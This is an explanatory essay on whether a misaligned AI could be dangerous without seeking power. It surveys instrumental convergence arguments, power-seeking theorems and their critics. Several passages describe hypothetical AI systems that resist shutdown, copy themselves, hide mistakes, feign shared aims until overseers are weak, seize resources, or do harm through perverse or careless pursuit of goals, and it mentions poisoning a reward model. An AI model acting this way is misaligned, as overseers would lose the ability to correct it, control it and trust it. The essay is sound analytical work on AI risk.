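# Can a powerful AI system with misaligned goals be dangerous if its goals do not lead it to seek power?

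## What does the question ask?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give a capable agent the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. It is the central step in the best-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. In this argument, people build a very capable system whose goals differ from what they wanted. Whatever those goals are, the system can pursue them better with more resources and cannot pursue them once someone switches it off. It therefore gathers power and resists its operators, and people permanently lose control.

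Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether misaligned goals would lead a powerful AI system to seek power, and about how strong a version of that claim is needed to argue that such a system would be dangerous. Their disagreement raises the question of how dangerous a powerful system would be if its misaligned goals didn't lead it to seek power. The usual argument for danger wouldn't apply to that system, but it isn't obvious how much of the danger would disappear.

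### Goals, misalignment and power

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. When someone buys a plane ticket to visit her sister, the visit is the final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. Some goals can be both, such as survival, which most people value for itself and also need for nearly everything else they plan to do.

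A *misaligned goal* is a goal whose pursuit leads to outcomes that the people responsible for the system, or those it affects, do not want. Some philosophers apply the word to behaviour instead. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and the system's objectives caused it. If a trading program with the right objective loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is mistaken but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour in this sense is competent, and Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target, as opposed to a nuclear plant that melts down.

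Misalignment can also be trivial. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal is misaligned, but there is no reason to worry about it. How bad the results of misalignment are depends on the goal and on what the system can do to pursue it.

"Powerful" can refer to a system's abilities or to the power people have given it. Carlsmith has the first sense in mind when he discusses systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real influence, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second sense is *delegated power*, the access, resources and authority that people have given a system, such as a budget, passwords or the controls of a power station. *Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep control,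 resources or options beyond what people have given. A system can therefore be extremely powerful without seeking power, because its owners gave it that power.

### The claim about most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) made the first well-known statement of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The version in the conference proceedings, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard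 for anyone's safety.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk whose transcript he later approved, Omohundro (2009) explained why a robot that values only chess would try to avoid being switched off. Once off, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows the shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own values. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess, and nothing in a goal about chess gives the robot a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later condensed the point about shutdown, saying that if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then the robot should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to any activity that the robot must be running to carry out.

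The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a thesis. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and so, he concluded, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

- self-preservation;
- keeping one's final goals unchanged;
- better reasoning and knowledge;
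- better technology;
- more resources.

His example is a superintelligent system that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself.

In Bostrom's account, an agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or that has equally strong competitors, may find that gathering more isn't worthwhile. But he thought that a modest goal offers less protection than one might expect. An agent that has to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to keep checking that it had made 32, provided that it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing that mattered by checking.

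He paired the claim with the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a system's intelligence does not guarantee that its goals will match people's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's thesis is about what agents have reason to do, and much more has to happen before people lose control of AI systems. Carlsmith set out the missing steps as six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 appeal to instrumental convergence. Premise 5 also draws on it to explain why people could not just switch the systems off.

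| Premise (by 2070) | Does it lean on convergence? |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. | No |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | No |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway. | Yes: if power helps with nearly every goal, useful goals that give no reason to seek it are hard to find |
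| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, more than $1 trillion in total. | Yes: convergence supplies the reason to seek power |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Partly: convergence explains why the systems would resist shutdown |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | No |

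Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. He told readers not to give such numbers much weight.

Premise 3 concerns only systems that seek power in unintended ways, which are a subset of misaligned systems. A system that misallocates electricity every winter but never seeks more control would count as a success under this premise. If convergence fails, premise 3 could therefore be false even if many AI systems are misaligned.

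If the argument failed, that would not show that AI is safe. Carlsmith writes that he is examining one specific worry about AI among many, and that some of the others also concern existential catastrophe.

### Two readings of the question

"Its goals do not lead it to seek power" could mean that the goals of one particular system give it no reason to seek power. This is the *single-system reading*. Carlsmith, who treats convergence as an empirical generalisation with possible exceptions, describes a possible exception. An AI system runs an electrical grid that serves two towns. Its designers want both towns to have electricity, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. It might plan with great sophistication to do this and still rate any plan that involved unintended power-seeking very low by its own criteria.

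Carlsmith also describes a system for which power would be useful but whose planning never considers it, perhaps because training removed that habit of thought. This case is less reassuring, because the system still has a reason to seek power. He finds it possible but delicate, because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently fail to consider it.

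The single-system reading also requires that the system's goals give it no reason to seek power in any situation it will actually meet. Whether an agent has such a reason depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. Carlsmith observes that most people will never try to found a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, a system that shows no interest in power when it is hard to get may seek it when it is easy to get. The goals must also not include power as a final goal, because a system that valued control for its own sake would seek it even without instrumental convergence.

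The phrase could instead express a doubt about goals in general. On this *general reading*, the claim that most goals give a reason to seek power is false or unproven. Thorstad's paper supports only the view that it is unproven. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish the claim in a form strong enough to predict that AI will disempower humanity.

People can infer much less from this about any particular system. Many goals could give a reason to seek power even if most do not. If one misaligned goal in ten gave such a reason, and companies deployed three hundred systems with assorted misaligned goals, about thirty would have a reason to seek power. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power.

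The single-system reading is therefore the better test of what danger remains when a system has no reason to seek power. On the general reading, nobody knows whether a particular system has such a reason, so the danger from power-seeking may still be present. The system could also do any harm that it could do without a reason to seek power.

### What convergence explains

Many technologies do harm without seeking anything. Carlsmith calls the damage from plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns "passive". Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup. In the standard argument, instrumental convergence makes the AI case different, and it plays two roles.

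One role of power-seeking in the argument is to explain how a system comes to have power that nobody gave it. A program with only an office computer and a modest budget cannot disempower humanity. But if almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire money, computing capacity and influence, its starting position matters less, and the people who deployed it cannot work out the worst case from what they gave it.

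The other is to explain why the system would resist *correction*, which means people stopping it, changing its goal or undoing its effects. Each of these would usually leave its present goal less fully achieved, so a capable system might hide its mistakes, copy itself elsewhere or mislead its overseers. People could then no longer rely on noticing a fault and fixing it, as they ordinarily do with technology.

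Carlsmith writes that AI systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm, but that the harm is more easily limited by the power they already have, and that they won't fight to keep that power when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

If a misaligned system neither seeks power nor resists correction, that is a serious reason to worry less about it. The danger that remains depends on how much power people have delegated to the system, and on whether they notice the harm while they can still do something about it. Having only delegated power is a reassuring limit for a system that schedules meetings, but much less so for one that runs a country's power grid or designs viruses. A system that doesn't resist correction also won't necessarily help with it, because it may have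 no reason to report that anything is wrong.

### Where the harm comes from

A goal can lead to harm through the outcome it aims at. A demolition crew with the wrong address does harm by flattening the house it set out to flatten, even if the crew is skilled, careful and unambitious.

Harm can also come from *goal-specific means*, which are steps that serve one goal but may not serve most others. For example, a gardener who wants prize roses sprays them with an insecticide that kills her neighbour's bees. She has nothing against the bees, and the spray wouldn't help her with an unrelated goal such as learning the piano.

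Harm can also come from means that are useful for almost any goal. Suppose a shop manager who is desperate to finish a refurbishment takes money from the staff pension fund. The money would have helped with nearly any other plan too, so if convergence holds, agents with very different goals will want it. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives.

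In the electrical grid example, the aim itself leaves town B without electricity. If the system also cut off a hospital in B because that was the quickest way to free up supply for A, it would be using a goal-specific means. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, it would be seeking power. Carlsmith gives such hacking as an example of what the system has not done.

Excluding power-seeking rules out the hacking and the general human case of the raided pension fund, but not the dark town or the hospital. Some harm from all-purpose resources also remains possible, because a system can do damage with money or computing capacity that people gave it.

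### How much harm

"Dangerous" covers a very wide range, and the answer may differ from one part of it to another.

*Local* harm affects a limited number of people, and the society around them keeps functioning and can help. A blackout in one town is local, even if people die in it. *Catastrophic* harm means death or ruin on the scale of a country or the whole world, from which humanity recovers. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage roughly indicates where this begins, though a dollar figure is a poor measure of deaths. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith's definition, which loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, depends on how much the event reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach.

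The last two differ in permanence. A disaster could kill a large part of humanity and still not be existential, if the survivors rebuilt. The outcome in Carlsmith's sixth premise need not involve extinction, since people could live on with no say over their future. A system that doesn't seek power is unlikely to take away that say unless people put it in charge. It could more directly cause an existential catastrophe by killing everyone or doing damage that nobody could ever repair.

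An AI system can cause local harm with little more than a wrong goal and some authority to act on it, and Carlsmith readily grants that this can happen without power-seeking. He doubts that such harm would become existential. For that, it would have to reach everyone, or become irreversible, before people stopped a system that was doing nothing to resist being stopped.

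## How well supported is the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking?

Bostrom moved from the claim that certain things would be useful to many agents to the claim that many agents would pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, the three claims are:

- *Usefulness*: power would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them, in a wide range of situations.
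- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Someone can accept usefulness and still reject the other two.

### From usefulness to catastrophe

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent system would often have a reason to acquire *unlimited* resources, which is a much stronger claim than the widely accepted one that money, energy and computing capacity are useful. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that this conclusion depends on what it means to promote a goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless the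 umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom therefore needs to show that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin examines two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one that explains promotion in terms of probability and one in terms of fit, and argues that neither supports that claim.

Whichever account is right, the case that power is useful is strong for moderate amounts of power and much weaker for unlimited amounts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent needs enough money for the milk, but stopping to build up a fortune would delay the delivery.

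Something useful may still not be worth pursuing. Gallow's example, like Carlsmith's, is great wealth, which might help him but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. People sometimes reply that a superintelligent system could get power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the downsides are small without knowing what the agent wants. He is right about some downsides. If a system values every minute it spends calculating pi, a minute spent on anything else is a big loss, however clever the system is. But another downside, the risk of failure, depends on ability. A system that is far better at breaking into computers than people are at protecting them is less likely to fail if it tries, whatever it wants.

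Thorstad illustrates the step to catastrophic pursuit with a bank robbery. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might turn down power for similar reasons. To disempower humanity for its goals, it would have to either give that loss far too little weight or value something else so much that the amount it could realistically get outweighs the loss. Thorstad doubts that ordinary training errors would misalign a system this badly, partly because language models already understand a good deal about what people mean.

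### What the theorems prove

Many people are unpersuaded by informal arguments like Bostrom's, and several researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which studies Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds made up of separate states. An agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and its reward depends on the state it is in.

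The main idea behind the claim is that shutdown is only one of many outcomes an agent could value most. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in any one of *n* other states. If each of these outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, the probability that it prefers shutdown is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 25 per cent when *n* is 3 and 1 per cent when *n* is 99. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would therefore usually prefer to stay on, even though survival is not part of its goal.

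Turner and colleagues start from any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the same rewards among those states, so their theorems don't need to assume that every outcome is equally likely to be best. Suppose that shutdown and three other states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of the 24 possible orders, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. So even if the agent's actual goal makes shutdown best, three-quarters of the shuffled versions of that goal make it best to stay on.

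The general result compares two actions by the futures each leaves open to the agent. If the futures after one action include a copy of the futures after the other, with the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffles favour the action with more futures as favour the other. This holds however impatient the agent is, provided it has no other way to reach the states in those futures. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so it is usually the action with fewer futures. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. On most shuffles, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer.

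One limitation of the theorems is that they cover only optimal behaviour, and no real system behaves optimally. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed much of this in 2022 by showing that similar tendencies appear in many decision procedures that are far from optimal, as long as the procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its settings can point it at different outcomes. A satnav is retargetable because someone can type in a new address. If 99 out of 100 addresses are across the river, most settings will send the car over the bridge, even if the satnav is mediocre at finding routes.

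Designers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. The theorems show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad develops this complaint in his later paper by imagining that he can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the values, 18 of the 24 arrangements make a crime the best option. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that he could easily have had any of the other arrangements. Similarly,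 we can't work out how likely training is to produce a goal that favours staying on by counting how many shuffled goals do.

This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal explanation of the work, presents the result as a regularity across different goals and explicitly offers no advice on when to seek power for one's own goals. But the objection doesn't show that training will produce safe goals. People train AI systems to get things done, and most tasks require the system to keep running at least until it has finished. The goals that training produces could therefore favour staying on more often than random goals do, though they could also favour it less often.

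Thorstad also argues that the threat in the theorems would be suspiciously easy to fix. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, most shuffles would then favour going to Dreamland, so we could make AI safe by telling systems about it.

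A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If a thousand dream states count as one outcome, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is one state in the model.

The reply does not refute the claim for agents whose goals are about the outside world. Such an agent has a good reason to group the dreams together, because the outside world goes on without it in all of them. It will seldom find shutdown or Dreamland the best option if it could improve the outside world by its own standards. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what the agent cares about, and Omohundro argued for something close to it without a theorem.

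Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems don't establish that agents would seek power in a harmful way. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power doesn't establish this either, because an agent that wants to be in the best position to achieve its goals might want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

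A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals more with resources. It divides a universe into regions, and an agent has preferences about each region and can move resources between them. The agent will drain a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere. This closely resembles the feared catastrophe, but the result assumes that the agent doesn't care about the region, and Thorstad wants an argument for that assumption when the region has people in it.

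He is right that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. It would still matter a great deal if most capable systems avoided shutdown, because a system that stayed on could do more damage than its operators would have allowed, even if it did not aim to rule anyone.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants almost all of Bostrom's assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who chooses rationally and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether existential catastrophe would be the default outcome of creating her. Bostrom cautiously suggests that it would, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says so outright.

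Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could go. We don't expect the number to be higher for one world than for another, it is as likely to be above the average as below it, and knowing it for one world doesn't help us predict it for the others. Sia's actions are part of how the world goes, so she can care about them too. If she loves calculating pi, she might not want to stop to seize anyone's resources.

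On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When she has three or more options, however, some can be more likely than others to be her first choice, and Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several possible worlds, so it is rarely extreme. If each world's value is drawn from the same bell curve, the value of an act with an equal chance of leading to any of four worlds varies half as much as the value of an act with a certain result. The certain act is therefore more often the best option and more often the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

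Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she could choose either *a* or *b* with her present desires, but would certainly choose *a* with new ones. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of two worlds. If she changes them, she gets a third world. When the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three. Gallow considers this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

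In 2025, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed even the claim that agents have instrumental reason to keep their goals, raising what they call a timing problem. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to their ends, but not to keep any particular ends. This seems right about the agent after the change. It is less convincing about the moment of choice, when an agent that still wants paperclips can foresee that changing its goal will mean fewer of them. The problem also applies only to keeping one's goals, so someone could accept it and still think that most agents have reason to survive and gather resources.

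Gallow's remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for five days. Only one of her five plans takes the first prize, so she will probably wait. The same bias can lead her to risk her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play, because more of her plans begin that way.

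Gallow doesn't think these biases make catastrophe the default. A plan to eliminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because its success would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And even if a bias makes Sia more likely to do something, Sia may still be unlikely to do it. For example, if someone asks Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

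His equal-odds result has a serious limitation, however, because it compares complete plans, whereas convergence is a claim about how most plans begin. Suppose a traveller can buy a car and drive to any one of 100 towns, or walk to any one of four. If each of these 104 plans is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 96 per cent chance that she buys the car, because 100 of the plans begin that way. Acquiring money or better technology could work in the same way, and none of Gallow's examples includes a step like this. The bias he describes towards later choices captures part of this effect. The bias he describes against uncertainty may counteract it, because Sia can't easily foresee what she would do with better technology. Gallow doesn't calculate which bias would be stronger in a realistic decision.

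Sia's desires are also very unlike the goals people would give a machine. A system that wants digits of pi doesn't care about most differences between worlds, and if we know how much it likes one world, we can often guess how much it likes a similar one.

### Power as a range of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the idea that most goals favour power, with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings than the earlier theorems. He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent with more power can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He again treats the agent's goals as random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no ranking of outcomes ruled out, but he assumes that the agent cares about something.

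If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival fits this description quite well. A dead agent cannot affect anything, so it has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney adds money, energy and computing capacity more tentatively, since the claim that they help with *every* goal requires considerable idealisation.

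Gallow had already objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue our ends without any cost, then it is useful in the same way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they also show that agents will take risks for power. He admits that real options will rarely, if ever, be so easy to compare, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

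He therefore tries looser ways of comparing ranges, and some of them still make a random agent more likely than not to choose the position with more power. But he also proves that no complete ranking can do this for every pair of positions. Suppose that there are five possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other four equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/7 and leaves the other four at 1/7 each. Which position is better depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

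| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (four good outcomes, one bad) | 1 | 6/7 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, four bad) | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Unless we know something about the agent's goals, we can't say which position gives it more of the kind of power it is likely to want.

An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power does tend to reduce another's. So seeking power would lead a system to disempower people only if what it wants conflicts with what they want.

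### Which agents have a reason to seek power?

Convergence is most informative about agents that could get absolute power or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than having it, whatever its goals are. Tarsney thinks near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power.

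Whether it is worthwhile for an agent to seek power can depend greatly on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose a system expects to achieve 90 per cent of what it wants if it leaves people in charge. Trying to take over would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the system expected to achieve only 5 per cent of what it wants under human control, any chance above 5 per cent would be enough.

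Open-ended goals tend to put a system in the second position. The milk carrier gets nearly everything it wants by going to the shop, whereas a system that wants as many digits of pi as possible could always calculate more with more computers. Even one open-ended goal might give a system with many goals a reason to seek power, if the system cares about that goal enough. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests that a modest goal may not protect us when the system gives up nothing by gaining more power. A modest goal protects us much better when power is risky or slow to acquire.

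An agent might also be averse to seeking power, and refuse to do it even when it would help. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still favour power on balance. But AI developers aren't in this state of ignorance. They can try to train an aversion to power into a system, and we can't work out how often they would succeed from theorems about random goals.

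The case for power-seeking is strongest for an agent that judges its options only by their outcomes, has an open-ended goal, expects to achieve little of it under human control, and has a good chance of gaining overwhelming power. For an agent with a short task, strong scruples or powerful rivals, the general arguments leave it mostly unclear whether it would seek power. Nobody has proved that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad and Gallow haven't proved the opposite either, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

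Failing to prove catastrophic pursuit is also less reassuring than it may sound, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power is more than enough to worry about.

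## How can a system do harm if it does not seek power?

To see how a superintelligent system could do harm without seeking power, we can take a story in which an AI system does harm and remove its every motive to survive, gain resources or resist correction. The system keeps its final goal, its abilities and its delegated power. Any harm that remains in the story could come from a system that never seeks power.

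A system that does not seek power can still do harm in four ways. It may aim at a bad outcome, or it may aim at a good one but use harmful means. Its goal may leave out something that the system damages while pursuing that goal. Or it may aim to get a particular thing that people also need.

### Aiming at a bad outcome

A goal may allow many methods that the person who set it never thought of. A capable system can find one of these, and will choose it if it better achieves the goal as stated. Bostrom called this *perverse instantiation* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a summary of the argument written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes a system whose goal is to make people smile. Its programmers imagine it telling jokes, but it would be more efficient to paralyse everyone's face in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere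 with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it could put electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

A superintelligent system would presumably know that its programmers didn't mean this. Bostrom argues that knowing this wouldn't change its aim, because its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant. He adds that it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their aim until they were too weak to stop it.

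The removal test takes out the system's pretence, which serves to avoid correction, and any campaign to gain access to people's faces. But the system still rates paralysis above jokes, and it could act on that if a government had already put it in charge of a vaccination programme. People would have a better chance of catching it than in Bostrom's version, because they might get an honest answer about what was in the injections, but only if they asked.

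A designer can also specify a bad outcome by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they once got a goal exactly backwards at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People looked at four continuations and picked the best, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. Training then pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted reward *r*. Because a model that chases reward alone drifts into gibberish, the researchers also subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2. The full score for a piece of text was

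*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*),

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives to it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model was now maximising −*r* while still being penalised for departing from natural English, so it learned to write fluent text that people would hate. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line, would have allowed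 any rater to stop the training.

The model in this story did not seek power. It wrote roughly one sentence at a time, had no plans for its own future, and didn't resist correction. The mistake lasted as long as it did because nobody was awake to correct it.

The case also shows why a mistake in a goal can be worse than a mistake elsewhere. The AI researcher Katja Grace made this point in 2014 in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A satnav given the wrong address will guide you competently to the wrong place, while one with crossed wires will probably not work at all. The bug at OpenAI was like a wrong address because it left the model's ability to write intact.

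Researchers have also seen reversed preferences since 2019. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven others. The researchers used bad data on purpose, but developers use reward models to train most modern language models, so a fault in a reward model could easily carry over to the models it helps train.

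### Harmful means to a good outcome

A system can aim at exactly what people want and still do terrible things to get it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

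Trials need patients with the right tumours, and recruiting them takes time, so the system can save time by giving people those tumours. This is a goal-specific means, because it would help with hardly any other goal.

Suppose the system has no preference about being switched off and does not seek more laboratories. If people have put it in charge of a set of trials, it will still give the volunteers tumours, because that brings the cure closer. But it will give tumours to everyone alive only if it can already reach them all. Russell's system must either have had that reach from the start or acquired it during those few weeks. If it acquired that reach, that part of the story is power-seeking. The removal test takes that part out and leaves a system that injures patients at the hospitals that trusted it, which is still horrifying, but humanity survives.

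Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would take instructions so literally. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, answering that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that a language model will fill in much of what plain-English instructions leave out. It is weaker evidence about goals that a system picks up in training, since a model could give the right answer in conversation and still act on different priorities when it runs a trial.

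### Damage to things the goal leaves out

The tumours in Russell's story help the system reach its goal. A system can also do damage that doesn't help it reach its goal, because the goal gives it no reason to be careful.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines that learn to play war games could do this kind of harm. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water while his master is away. The broom is about to drown him when the master comes back. It endangers the boy because its task does not include stopping when there is enough water, not because it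 aims to harm him or take over the house.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned this worry into a research problem called *negative side effects*. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything it could ruin.

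An objective about one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. If a robot is judged only on speed, and going round a vase takes one second longer, saving that second outweighs protecting the vase, even if the vase is priceless or a sleeping cat is there instead. Amodei and colleagues note that even a tiny advantage for the task could justify a major disruption of everything else. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that than improve it.

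The removal test does not change what happens to the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple simulated world of this kind, in which the agent gets a reward only for reaching a target square. In a similar world in *Parenting* (2019), an agent whose only goal is speed does best by pushing a box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. The agent has no use for the box, and nobody is trying to stop the agent.

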